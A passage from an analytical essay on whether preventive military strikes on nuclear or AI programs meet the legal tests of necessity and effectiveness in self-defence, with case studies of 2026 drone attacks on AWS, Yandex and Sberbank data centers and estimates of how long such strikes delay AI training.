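The opposing legal argument rests on what "necessary" means. Force that cannot help avert an attack is not necessary to avert it. Gill takes this view in his slides, writing that force is neither necessary nor proportionate if it is not "instrumental in warding off or forestalling further attack".

### What a defensive strike has to achieve

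Cohen and Shany and their opponents can both be right, because "effective" has several meanings. A critic who says that a strike must be effective might mean any of these:

- The defender must be able to win the war.
- The strike must help to avert the attack.
- The strike must end the threat for good.

The Polish example shows that the law cannot require a defender to be able to win. Otherwise, small states, which most need the ban on force, would have no right to resist much stronger neighbours. It also shows that a defender need not end the threat for good. If the Polish army had thrown the Germans back in September 1939, nobody would call its defence unlawful just because Germany could have rebuilt its forces and returned in the spring.

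But the example does not show that a useless act can be necessary. Polish soldiers who held a river crossing obstructed the invasion, even if they could hold it for only a day. Britain and France had also promised to help, so Poland had a military reason to hold out. If Polish aircraft had instead bombed a German toy factory that had nothing to do with the war, Poland's right to resist the invasion would not have made that raid necessary.

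Chinkin and Kaldor (2017), in *Self-Defence as a Justification for War*, list a reasonable prospect of success among the five conditions scholars usually give for a just war, along with just cause, last resort, right authority and proportionality. They write that legality under the UN Charter depends instead on whether the force is a purely defensive response to aggression. This supports Cohen and Shany's claim that a state's chances of winning do not determine its legal rights, but it does not help a state whose bombing has no defensive effect.

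O'Meara (2025) argues in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* that striking the chosen target must also serve a defensive purpose. He writes that a state should in principle direct force against the source of the attack, and only against military targets connected with it. The oil platforms judgment shows that this connection may have to be close, since a strike can hamper an enemy a little and still fail the test.

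O'Meara also considers whether a method would work. He notes that a cyber operation may be a poor defence against an attacker with few computers to hit, in which case the defender would need physical force. That reasoning makes sense only if a state chooses force for its effect on the attack.

The Chatham House phrase "likely to be effective" describes the peaceful alternative, but a fair reading also has to consider the strike's chances. Suppose diplomacy has a 40 per cent chance of averting an attack and bombing has a 20 per cent chance. The state does not need to bomb, because diplomacy offers better protection. Yet a government that considered only whether diplomacy was "likely" to be effective might conclude that it may bomb.

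### Delaying an attack and delaying a capability

Wilmshurst wrote of ending an attack or averting an imminent one. A strike that only delays the enemy can avert an imminent attack, although a strict reader could object that postponing an attack is not averting it, since the strike may not end or avert the attack permanently. Suppose an enemy fleet is about to sail, and the threatened state sinks it in harbour. The enemy could build another fleet in two years, but the state has still averted the attack that was imminent. If a new fleet prepares to sail, that will be a new attack, to be judged on its own facts.

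A strike on an unfinished weapons program differs from a strike on a fleet about to sail because it delays a capability that the rival may never decide to attack with. To show that the delay helps avert an armed attack, a government would need evidence that the rival would use the capability to attack and that the time gained would make the attack less likely or less harmful. Israel's public case in 2025 was weak on the first point because American intelligence agencies did not think Iran had even decided to build a bomb.

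Delay is most useful to a state that can use the extra time. O'Meara writes that force is unnecessary if a state can "reliably and completely thwart" a cyberattack with passive defences such as firewalls and software patches. He adds that a state may combine force with other measures. A strike that only delays an AI program can be valuable as part of such a combination.

Suppose a hostile state is about to use an AI model in one data center to attack a neighbour's power grid, and the attack would kill enough people to count as an armed attack. The neighbour's engineers know how to protect the grid, but the work will take three weeks and the attack is due tomorrow. A strike that disables the data center for a month would be enough, even if the owner could then get it running again. If the work took only an hour, the engineers could finish before the attack and the strike would be unnecessary.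 The legal case for the strike depends on the grid being exposed for those three weeks, so the data center only has to stay disabled for that long.

Suppose the neighbour has no such plan and expects to face the same attack a month later with the same defences. Postponing an imminent attack still has some value, since people would be safe for that month and the attacker might change its mind. The strike could be lawful if force were the only option. But if the danger is a model that the rival has not finished training, there is no imminent attack to postpone, and the defender's case rests entirely on forecasts.

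Some supporters of strikes would say that any delay leaves a hostile government less time to use a dangerous weapon. That is a real benefit if the government might use it, and its size depends on how likely that is and how long the delay lasts. But Wilmshurst's commentary required "a circumstance of irreversible emergency", and a general wish to shorten a future period of danger falls well short of that.

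### Does the Polish example apply to a first strike?

Poland was already under attack when it fought back. If it had not fought, the German army would still have crossed the country, so the alternative to force was surrender. A state considering bombing an unfinished program can usually wait instead, and it may still have a right to defend itself if an attack later becomes imminent.

This makes it harder for a state that strikes first to use the Polish argument. A state under invasion does not have to show that resistance will change the result, because it is resisting an attack that is plainly happening. A state that strikes first has to show that there would otherwise be an attack. If the strike is unlikely to prevent that attack, the state has started a war and gained very little protection.

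Supporters of the last-window argument think that waiting may leave a state with no effective defence. Their argument makes the strike's expected effect more important, because a government that says it must act now, before action becomes useless, has to believe that acting now would help.

Cohen and Shany could reply that Israel was not striking first. They mainly argued that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict, which had begun by October 2023 at the latest, and that the June 2025 strikes escalated it. They wrote that Hamas and the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, were still firing rockets at Israel almost daily with Iran's substantial involvement. They admitted that Iran's links to Hamas looked weaker than its links to the other groups. If this description is right, Israel was closer to Poland's position than its critics allowed.

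Even so, the bombing had to be connected to the attacks. Marko Milanovic, in an exchange quoted in Just Security, said he could not see how an occasional Hezbollah or Houthi missile could make it necessary and proportionate to bomb Iran's nuclear facilities. Destroying centrifuges does not stop rockets from Yemen. Cohen and Shany answered that a state at war need not ignore a dramatic change in the danger it faces and may respond to an expected escalation before it is imminent. They are arguing for a wider defensive purpose, and the Polish example does not support that argument.

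### Hopeless defence in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers have discussed much the same problem for individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) retells an example that Daniel Statman gave in 2008. Wayne is trapped in a shelter, surrounded by a gang that intends to kill him. He can shoot one or two of them, but that almost certainly won't save him. If defensive harm is allowed only when it is necessary to avert a threat, Wayne seems to have a duty to die without firing, because nothing he does will avert this one. Statman thought a theory with this result must be wrong.

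Most philosophers accept some version of what Statman calls the success condition. *Honorable Survivors*, a feminist reply to Statman, describes the dominant view as requiring that defensive harm have a reasonable chance of success. It also discusses Helen Frowe's case of a woman who cannot stop a rapist but breaks his wrist while resisting, and hardly anyone thinks she acts wrongly.

Statman answers that victims who resist defend their honour even when they cannot save their lives or bodies, so their resistance does succeed at something. Other philosophers suggest that hopeless resistance is a fitting protest against the wrong, or that it punishes the attackers or gives them what they deserve. Joseph Bowen objects that the appeal to honour would permit too much harm.

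These answers offer little help to a state that wants to bomb a rival's program. International law does not recognise honour or protest as purposes of self-defence, and it forbids using force as punishment. The moral argument also depends on a wrong that is already happening. Wayne can assert his dignity against people who are trying to kill him, but it is hard to see how a government could assert its own by bombing engineers whose work might one day help someone attack it.

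Another case in the encyclopedia shows the limit of the intuition about Wayne. A poisoner has given her victim a fatal dose over several weeks, and there is no antidote. On some accounts the victim may not kill her, because killing her would do nothing about the threat. It would only be revenge, whereas Wayne at least obstructs the people attacking him.

Bowen is also inclined to separate necessity from effectiveness. In his view, an act could be necessary for a given chance of averting a threat even if that chance is too low to justify the harm. So if bombing were a state's only way to get a one-in-ten chance of stopping an attack, it would be necessary for that chance. Whether that chance justifies the deaths the bombing would cause is a separate question, which lawyers would probably discuss under proportionality.

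### Comparing the options

Under the usual definition, harm is necessary if the defender could not avert the threat by doing less harm. Seth Lazar argues in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) that this is too simple, because it treats all the options as equally likely to work. Suppose a defender can either shoot an attacker dead, with a 90 per cent chance of saving his own life, or disarm her and break her rib, with a 50 per cent chance. Under the usual definition, he must disarm her, since that could work and does less harm. If "could" is read loosely enough, he must do so even with only a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Lazar objects that this ignores the defender's interests.

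He compares options by the harm each one risks and its chance of averting the threat. He gives harm to an attacker less moral weight than the same harm to the defender or a bystander, because the attacker is responsible for the threat.

To illustrate such a comparison, suppose the attacker's death counts for a quarter as much as the defender's, and the broken rib is minor enough to ignore. Shooting the attacker rather than disarming her raises the defender's chance of survival from 50 to 90 per cent, a gain of 0.4 of a life. This outweighs the 0.25 of a life assigned to the attacker's death, so shooting is necessary. If disarming her had a 70 per cent chance of working, shooting would gain only 0.2, and the defender would have to disarm her. The weight of a quarter is arbitrary, but the result fits the intuition, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that lethal force becomes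 harder to justify as the milder option becomes more likely to work.

Under this comparison, delay is a matter of degree. A strike on a data center does not have to guarantee anything, but it has to reduce the danger by more than inspections, export controls or stronger defences would, and by enough to justify the extra harm. Much of that harm would fall on people whose interests are not discounted as an attacker's are, such as night-shift technicians or patients in a hospital whose records are on the same servers. A strike that gained little more time than a less harmful measure would therefore be hard to justify.

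Lazar was writing about ethics, and no court has adopted his test. But it leads to much the same result as Roberto Ago's comparison of force with peaceful measures.

### What the attacker could know beforehand

A government has to decide whether to strike before it knows what the strike will achieve. Lazar thinks it makes most sense to judge necessity on the evidence available to the defender. In one of his examples, a man shoots an attacker without knowing that a hidden button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. The shooting was necessary on the evidence he had, but not on all the facts. Lazar adds that there is nearly always some way to stop an attacker without killing, if only the defender knew what it was. If hidden options counted, almost no lethal defence would be justified.

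International lawyers reach a similar result. O'Meara writes that the state under attack makes the first assessment, but that a court or, more often, other governments and international organisations make the final, objective judgement. This fits with Wilmshurst's good-faith standard, which protects a government whose target recovers faster than expected. A strike that nobody had good reason to think would work does not become lawful because it happens to succeed.

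What scholars learned about Iraq after the 1981 Osirak raid therefore cannot show that Israel broke the law by carrying it out. But governments have known for years that the raid may have made Iraq more determined to build a bomb, and they now have the American estimates of what the 2025 strikes on Iran achieved. A government planning a similar strike today has to take that record into account and would need to explain why its own target would respond differently.

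Hindsight is also less useful for judging preventive strikes than for judging defence against an imminent attack. After a state has sunk a fleet in harbour, investigators can look for sailing orders. Wilmshurst saw a "fatal flaw" in the doctrine of prevention because it deals with threats that have not yet materialised, so nobody can check afterwards whether force was lawful. People have disputed for more than forty years when Iraq would have had a bomb without the raid. When later events cannot settle whether the danger was real, the quality of the evidence before the strike matters even more.

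### Bombing the same program again

If a strike only delays a program, the attacker will eventually have to decide whether to bomb it again. Lawyers disagree about whether each attack in a continuing war needs its own justification. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, holds that necessity and proportionality govern only the first decision to respond to an armed attack with force. Cohen and Shany think that state practice generally supports him. But they prefer the view that both conditions apply throughout the conflict, which they describe as more dominant among scholars. Gill shares this view because he thinks the conditions would otherwise be virtually meaningless.

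Dinstein's view would make repeated strikes much easier to justify, if the first use of force was lawful and the war had not ended. To decide when a war has ended, Cohen and Shany borrow a test from the International Committee of the Red Cross, under which military operations have come to a general close once it is reasonable to rule out their resumption. Between bitter enemies, that might not happen for decades. Gill sets a tighter limit. He thinks the right of self-defence lapses after a "prolonged and sustained cessation" of the attack. He doesn't say how many months this takes, so lawyers could argue about whether the eight months between the two wars with Iran were long enough.

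Gill's limit is better suited to strikes that delay a program, because rebuilding a laboratory is not an attack. If a rival stops shooting and starts to replace its centrifuges or chips, a second strike needs the same justification as the first, including evidence that a new attack is imminent and that peaceful means would not work.

A state might argue that it still has a right of self-defense because of small hostile acts in the meantime, such as a series of cyber intrusions. O'Meara reports that many scholars would let a state count connected minor attacks as one armed attack, but he does not regard this as clearly established law. Even if it is, the state would still have to show that bombing the program would help to stop the intrusions.

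One strike can also create the conditions that an attacker later uses to justify the next. Cohen and Shany note that Israel's attack in October 2024 had weakened Iran's air defences, which gave Israel an opportunity to attack before Iran repaired them. That opportunity helps explain why Israel attacked in June 2025, but it does not show that Iran was about to attack. A state that kept damaging its rival's defences could keep creating such opportunities for itself.

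A strike may also destroy peaceful options, as happened when inspectors lost access to Iran's bombed sites. The encyclopedia describes a victim who could stop an attacker with a Taser but destroys it and is left with only a gun. Many people think the victim cannot then rely on necessity to justify killing the attacker. The philosopher Jonas Haeg thinks such choices count against a defender only when the attacker is not to blame for the threat, and that even then they only make the killing harder to justify. The comparison with Iran is imperfect, because Iran's government also chose to keep the inspectors out. But if a state could foresee that bombing would end inspections, it has a weaker claim to use their absence as a reason to bomb again.

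Proportionality limits the whole series of strikes. O'Meara applies it to the entire defensive operation, including its effects on civilians and other states. If a government bombs a program once a year for five years and each raid kills twenty civilians, the total to weigh is a hundred deaths. Philosophers disagree about whether harms that are each proportionate can be disproportionate together. The law is clearer, at least within a single operation, because the Court considered the whole operation in the oil platforms case.

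If a government says that its raids are all part of one continuing war, so that it need not justify each one separately, it has to answer for all the harm they cause together. If it says that each raid is a separate act, so that the deaths should not be added up, it has to prove each time that an armed attack was under way or imminent. Later raids are also likely to be harder to defend on either basis, because targets tend to become harder to hit, so each new attack may kill more people and gain less delay.

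## How long would a strike set an AI program back?

The usual argument that bombing an AI program would gain little time is that the owner can quickly replace the chips and that copies of the weights will survive somewhere else. Copies of the weights usually will survive, but how quickly the owner can replace the chips depends on whether it already has others it can use. Buying a large number of new chips and finding a building with enough power for them can take months or years.

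Nobody has measured how long a strike would delay a leading AI developer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left open how effective sabotage of AI projects would be and how long a country would need to make its own AI chips or build a data center. Since then, armed forces have attacked commercial data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine. Most of these centers provided cloud computing, so the attacks are only indirect evidence of how long a strike would delay AI training.

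A strike could cost an AI program four different things:

- An unfinished training run: the work done so far on a new model, and the compute needed to complete it.
- A finished model: the weights of a model that already works.
- Capacity to serve users: the chips that run finished models for customers, officials or soldiers.
- Research capacity: the chips, staff and records that a program uses to develop later models.

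A program can suffer one of these losses without the others. For example, it could keep every finished model but be unable to run any of them for a month.

### Copying a finished model

A large model may have a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each takes up one byte, the model is about a terabyte, which fits on a single drive in an ordinary computer. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so a 10-gigabit link, which carries ten billion bits a second, can move the model in about 13 minutes. If each parameter takes up two bytes, the transfer takes about 27 minutes.

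If a copy of a model's weights exists at a second site, the owner still has the finished model after a strike destroys the first site. Unlike a kilogram of Iran's enriched uranium, weights can be in ten places at once, and every copy works as well as the original.

But security rules may keep the number of copies low. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and each extra copy gives thieves another chance. A company that fears espionage may therefore keep its best model at one or two sites, encrypt it, and cap the speed at which data can leave the building. At 10 megabits a second, a terabyte would take more than nine days to copy out. An encrypted copy elsewhere would also be useless if the strike destroyed the only key.

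National laws can have a similar effect. In *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, Abuwasel (2026) warned that companies may lose data permanently if the law makes them keep backups in the region under attack. He was writing about business and government records, but a rule that confined model weights to a few secure sites in one country would create the same risk. The most secretive programs are therefore the most likely to lose a model, but they have good reason to keep at least one protected backup, since an ordinary fire could destroy the only copy.

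If the strike destroyed the last copy of the model, repeating a four-month training run would take about four months from the day the owner had as many chips as before. Better training methods might shorten that a little.

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. Developers cannot recall these weights, because deleting the original or changing the licence does not affect copies already downloaded. A strike on such a developer might slow its next model but would not remove the published one. Any government with enough chips can run a published model, even if its own program has just lost one.

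### How much of a training run survives

Training adjusts the weights a little at a time over weeks or months. In a run that uses thousands of chips, some chip or cable fails fairly often, so engineers routinely save checkpoints.

A checkpoint takes up more space than the finished weights because it also holds the training state. One common method stores each parameter and two running averages that guide its next adjustment, using four bytes for each of the three values. That makes twelve bytes per parameter, or twelve terabytes for a trillion parameters. A 10-gigabit link could copy this to another site in two hours and forty minutes, so an owner could do it every night.

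After a strike, the owner loses the work done since the last surviving checkpoint. Engineers may save a checkpoint every hour on drives close to the chips, which is enough to recover from a failed chip but not from a destroyed building. If they also send a copy elsewhere each night, they lose about a day of training. With a weekly copy, they lose up to a week. If they never send one, they lose the whole run, even if it was a day from finishing.

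The owner also needs chips to resume the run on. If the only chips available are a different make, engineers may have to rewrite much of the software. Even identical chips in another building need the training data, the right network and some testing, so the run could stop for days or weeks even with the checkpoint intact.

### The attacks on Amazon in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone hit near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from fighting the fires, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

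AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers that can take over from one another. According to Abuwasel, the attack critically impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time, so the usual backup arrangements failed. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down, which took the whole Bahrain region offline.

Most AWS customers recovered elsewhere. AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move their work after the first zone failed, and most did so before the second failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. In the Emirates, most customers restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach, according to a company notice reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

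But on 15 September AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. It was still working on the other two zones. In late October, almost eight months after the first attack, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that AWS was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and had promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

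That is a long time for one of the world's richest companies, but the risk of further attacks may explain part of it. Iran claimed another attack on Amazon's sites in Bahrain in July, and satellite images showed damage at two of them, according to *Mục tiêu 'đắt giá' trong chiến trận thời AI*, a Vietnamese report from Thanh Niên. A company has little reason to rush new equipment into a building that drones may hit again.

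### The attacks on Yandex and Sberbank

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, in Sasovo on the 8th, Kaluga on the 9th and Vladimir on the 11th. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, by Connor Martin, describes the attacks as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely, and Kaluga lost several modules, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

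Yandex took until the end of October to restore its main services. *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, summarises the public account of the recovery that the company gave on 2 December. Yandex's file storage service had kept copies at several sites and recovered access to 99.99 per cent of the files, but this took several weeks because engineers had to reassemble racks of drives. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the company's cloud business permanently lost 2.84 per cent of customer data, all of it belonging to customers without backups on its platform.

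Yandex also kept its three supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models, at Sasovo and Vladimir. They run on American Nvidia A100 chips, which sanctions make hard for Russia to buy. Martin, writing on 16 October, expected the strikes to set Russian AI back further for that reason. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) made a much stronger claim. Citing an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, it said the setback would last years, because cleaning the servers could take up to six months and replacing the damaged chips would take years.

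Yandex then denied that the machines were damaged. On 26 October it said that it had moved all three to other sites and would use them to train language models again, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that the machines do not depend on one another, so Yandex can put them in different places.

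Yandex has an interest in reassuring its customers, and nobody outside the company has confirmed its claim. But the forecast of a setback lasting years assumed that the chips were ruined, which now looks doubtful. Even if Yandex's claim is true, the strikes interrupted its training. Sasovo shut down after the attack on 8 October, so the two machines there had probably been idle for about 18 days when Yandex made its statement. Yandex gave no date for switching them back on.

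On 14 October, drones hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building at Balakovo. The attack on the city also killed one person and damaged homes, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Sberbank's services kept running because the site had not opened. The Russian state news agency RIA reported in 2024 that the site would house the country's most powerful supercomputer from 2027, according to the Greek outlet Newsbeast's *Ουκρανικά drones χτύπησαν το μεγαλύτερο data center της Ρωσίας* (2026). The strike may have delayed the supercomputer, but Sberbank has not announced a new opening date.

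Neither Russia nor Ukraine has stopped attacking data centers. Drones hit one belonging to the Russian internet company VK on 18 October, but VK's services stayed up. Russian drones hit another in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on the night of 2 December. CNews reported in *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) that nobody had disclosed how badly the center was damaged.

### Why cloud outages are weak evidence about AI training

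Headlines about cloud outages may make strikes look more damaging to AI training than they are. Bank apps have to work at all hours, so when Amazon's sites in the Emirates failed, customers of several banks and a ride-hailing company noticed at once. A training run has no customers, so if it stops for two days and the latest checkpoint survives, the owner gets the model about two days late.

The quick recovery of cloud customers could lead people to underestimate how long a strike would delay an AI program. A retailer's website needs a modest number of ordinary servers, and other providers have plenty. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips in one place, with very fast connections between them. Mint notes that spreading work over small local sites cannot replace these large clusters. A company might therefore have nowhere to move a training run, even if it could move its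 website out of Bahrain in a week.

Data losses in the cloud are also a poor guide to what an AI program would lose in a strike. Yandex lost the data of customers who had no backups on its platform. A program that has spent months training a model is much less likely than those customers to have no backup, unless its security rules forbid a second copy.

The Russian machines are also old. Nvidia released their A100 chips in 2020. According to CNews's *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА* (2026), the most powerful of the three, Chervonenkis, had fallen from 19th in the world in November 2021 to 101st in June 2026, before the drone attacks. Switching off such machines for a few weeks gives little idea of how losing a cluster of current chips would affect a leading developer.

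The attacks are still good evidence on two points. Data copied to another site nearly always survived, and customers left damaged data centers long before they were repaired.

### Reassigning chips and buying new ones

An owner that loses chips will first look to others it already has, which it can take from less urgent work such as serving customers or running small experiments. Yandex did this every night before the attacks. Valery Stromov, who runs its voice assistant and smart device business, told Forbes that an automatic system moves servers from answering requests to training models when traffic falls in the evening. Moving a large run to another building takes longer, because engineers have to copy the data and test the connections, but it still takes only days or weeks.

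After the strikes, Yandex opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job it said normally takes months. A source in the Russian IT industry told the newspaper Kommersant that new equipment could take up to six months to arrive, so Yandex probably built much of the zone from equipment it already owned or could get locally. It also arranged for three rival cloud companies to take in affected customers.

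Governments can prepare for a strike. On 2 November, Vladimir Putin ordered commercial data center operators to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity for online services that the state wants to keep running during attacks and internet shutdowns. If a government let its AI program use such a reserve, the program would recover faster from a strike.

Buying new chips is much slower. Kommersant's sources thought it would be nearly impossible to obtain a significant volume of servers in Russia before the end of 2026. Sanctions add to the delay there, but buyers elsewhere also face long waits. Memory chips, which AI processors and ordinary servers both need, were in short supply in 2026. Heavy data center construction worldwide has delayed some deliveries to the Gulf, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has delayed others.

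Export controls can turn a delay of months into one of years. Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, said in September 2026 that his bank and Yandex had trouble buying modern AI chips. Sberbank is considering Chinese chips, but its deputy head, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters that an even bigger obstacle is CUDA, the Nvidia software platform most of the industry uses. A company that switches to another make of chip has to adapt the programs it wrote for CUDA.

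The delay can also depend on the date of the strike. A rule that Washington published in July 2026 lets G42 and Core42, the two main AI computing companies in the Emirates, buy advanced American chips without an export licence until 6 April 2027. After that they lose this access unless they have become American companies or get Washington's agreement, as EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) explains. The same damage to their chips could therefore take longer to repair in May 2027 than in March. As with France and Osirak, the delay would depend partly on the supplier.

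New chips also need a building with electricity and cooling. The owner only has to replace the equipment if the old building and its power supply survive, but otherwise it may have to find or build another site. Sberbank announced the Balakovo data center in December 2020, started construction in 2021 and planned to finish in 2027, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026). A richer company with unrestricted access to equipment could probably build a large site faster, but not in a few weeks.

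Some owners can avoid most of this wait because they have capacity abroad. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts, and a strike on the Emirates would not damage it. A secret military program probably could not use a site in another country, because it would have to trust the host government with its work.

### Calculating the delay

Suppose a training run needs six more months on all its chips, and a strike removes 40 per cent of its compute. Assume for now that the latest checkpoint survives and that training speed is proportional to the number of chips.

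If the owner never replaces the lost chips, the run continues at 60 per cent of its old speed. It then takes 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 months, a delay of four months.

If the owner replaces all of them after three months, the run completes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 months' worth of work during the wait. It does the remaining 4.2 months of work at full speed and finishes after 7.2 months, a delay of 1.2 months.

In this second case, the run falls behind by 0.4 of a month for every month until the lost compute is replaced, so a three-month wait delays it by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 months. In general, the delay is the share of compute lost multiplied by the months until replacement, as long as the replacement arrives before the run would have finished without it.

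The table adds some variations.

| What happens after the strike | Months to finish | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| The owner never replaces the chips | 10 | 4 |
| Full replacement after three months | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| The same, but the run also stops for two weeks and loses a week of work | about 7.75 | about 1.75 |
| Spare chips replace half the loss at once, and new ones replace the rest after three months | 6.6 | 0.6 |
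| Spare chips replace the whole loss at once | about 6 | near zero |

If the strike removes all the compute instead of 40 per cent, and the program has no spare chips, the delay equals the whole wait for new ones. With the wait that Kommersant's source expected for Yandex's equipment, the program would lose six months.

The delay also depends on when the strike comes. Suppose the training run needs one more month. On 60 per cent of its chips, it would finish in about 1.7 months, a delay of around three weeks, even if no replacement chips arrived before then. A strike that leaves a program with a checkpoint and most of its chips gains the least time when the model is nearly finished, which is when a frightened government would most want to act. A strike that destroyed every checkpoint would cause the longest delay then, because a nearly finished run has the most work to lose.

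Real training runs would not follow the arithmetic exactly. Spare chips may be spread across several buildings with slow connections between them, in which case they add less speed than the same number of chips in one building. The owner may also finish on time by training a smaller model, but that model might lack the capability the attacker feared.

### Serving users and doing research

Lost serving capacity is the easiest of the four losses to work around, because a finished model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train, and its owner can serve different users from different sites. The owner can rent chips or make customers wait. It can also limit some features, as Yandex did while it restored its services.

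The owner also decides which users lose service. Yandex said its payments business restored people's access to their money before it turned to loans and transaction histories. A government at war would probably put its armed forces first. Suppose a strike removes 40 per cent of the chips that serve a model, and the army needs only 5 per cent of the original number. Ordinary customers might wait weeks for normal service, but the army could keep all of its access. An attacker that wants to stop a military use of AI would gain very little from such a strike, even if the strike caused outages across the country.

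A company that takes chips from users to rescue a training run loses revenue and may lose customers, some perhaps permanently. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* cites industry sources who said that some Russian companies had begun moving their work to other countries. Such losses would matter less to a state program that does not depend on customers.

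A loss of research capacity takes longer to assess because its effects show up later. Researchers use chips to test ideas on small models before they commit to a large one. If the owner takes those chips to finish a training run, the current model may arrive on time and the next one late. Suppose research uses as many chips as the run does, and the owner borrows 40 per cent of them for three months. Research then loses 1.2 months' worth of computing, the same amount the run would have lost without the borrowed chips. The owner has moved the delay from the current model to the next, so an attacker that looked only at the current one would think the strike had failed.

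Losing chips for experiments does not always slow progress proportionally, because researchers can drop their least promising tests first and use the time to analyse results they already have. Their code and records are as easy to copy as weights, and most of a large developer's staff work in offices away from its data centers.

A lasting loss of skilled people would be harder to recover from. Martin blames Russia's weak position in AI partly on its lack of advanced chips and partly on the departure of engineers after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Nobody has estimated how many months of delay either caused.

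### Delay and the pace of the field

Whether four months is a long delay depends on how fast other developers are moving. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. By that measure, a leading closed developer would lose about its whole lead over open models in the four-month delay from the worked example, and less than a third of it in a delay of 1.2 months.

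The same delay matters less to a program that is already behind. Sberbank thinks it trails the world's leaders by up to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university that Martin cites puts Russia's lag at as much as three to five years. Four more months would be a serious setback if Sberbank is right but a minor one if the university is. The estimates differ too much for anyone to measure the October strikes' effect on Russia's position with any confidence. Martin expected the strikes to have minimal effect on the global race.

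Published models also limit how long a strike can keep a program from a given capability. Suppose a state program is on course to reach some capability in March, but a strike delays its model by four months, to July. If an open model with the same capability is released in May, the state can download it then, so the strike has delayed its access to the capability by only two months.

The state still needs enough chips to run what it downloads, so a strike that destroyed nearly all of its compute could set it back by more than four months. Four months is also an average, and open models may be much further behind in some skills than in others. Developers may not release a model that is good at designing weapons or breaking into power grids. If a program is building something that nobody else will release, it has no substitute to download, and the strike sets it back by the full delay to its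 own run.

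## What would have to be tried before an AI data center was bombed?

Governments that argue about bombing a nuclear program can usually point to a record of what they tried first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets limits, and inspectors report on whether states comply. Lawyers disagree about whether diplomacy with Iran had failed by June 2025, but the offers, refusals and dates they argue about are known.

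AI has no comparable record. No treaty obliges a state to declare a large training run or limits its size, and no international agency inspects data centers. A government that wants to strike has to prove that force was necessary, but it would have only its own intelligence to offer about a program that no neutral body had examined.

The government would be partly right to answer that it cannot exhaust alternatives that do not exist, because the Chatham House phrase "no practical alternative" refers to real options. But a state can propose an inspection even if no treaty requires one. If it never proposed one, or refused limits that its rival offered, it can hardly cite the absence of inspectors as proof that bombing was the only option left.

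### The peaceful options

Under Ago's comparison, a peaceful option needs to gain only about as much time as a strike would. Nobody has measured how fast these options work against an AI program, so the times in the table are rough judgements.

| Option | In place by November 2026? | How fast could it work? | What would suggest it is futile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct demands and talks | Yes | Days to make a demand, weeks or more to settle it | A clear refusal, or proof that the owner broke an agreed pause |
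| US-China incident channel | Agreed, but with no public rules | Hours, once it has staff | Alerts that go unanswered |
| Inspections or verified limits | No | Perhaps weeks for one site, years for a treaty | Refusal of a specific offer that binds both sides |
| Export controls | Yes, for states that control the supply | Months | Enough chips already installed, or arriving by other routes |
| Security Council | Yes | Days to meet | A veto |
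| Defensive preparation | Partly | Hours to years, depending on the defence | Evidence that the attack would succeed anyway |

After the Oil Platforms case, a demand would be useful evidence only if it named the training run or the site and specified a sufficient limit. But a precise demand also reveals what the government making it knows and gives the owner time to copy the model's weights to other sites. The government could argue that it would lose its only chance to act if it made a demand first. That might be true on the eve of an attack, but the argument is weak if the government had watched the program for a year and could have raised the matter earlier.

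### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the purpose of the talks as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or limits on training.

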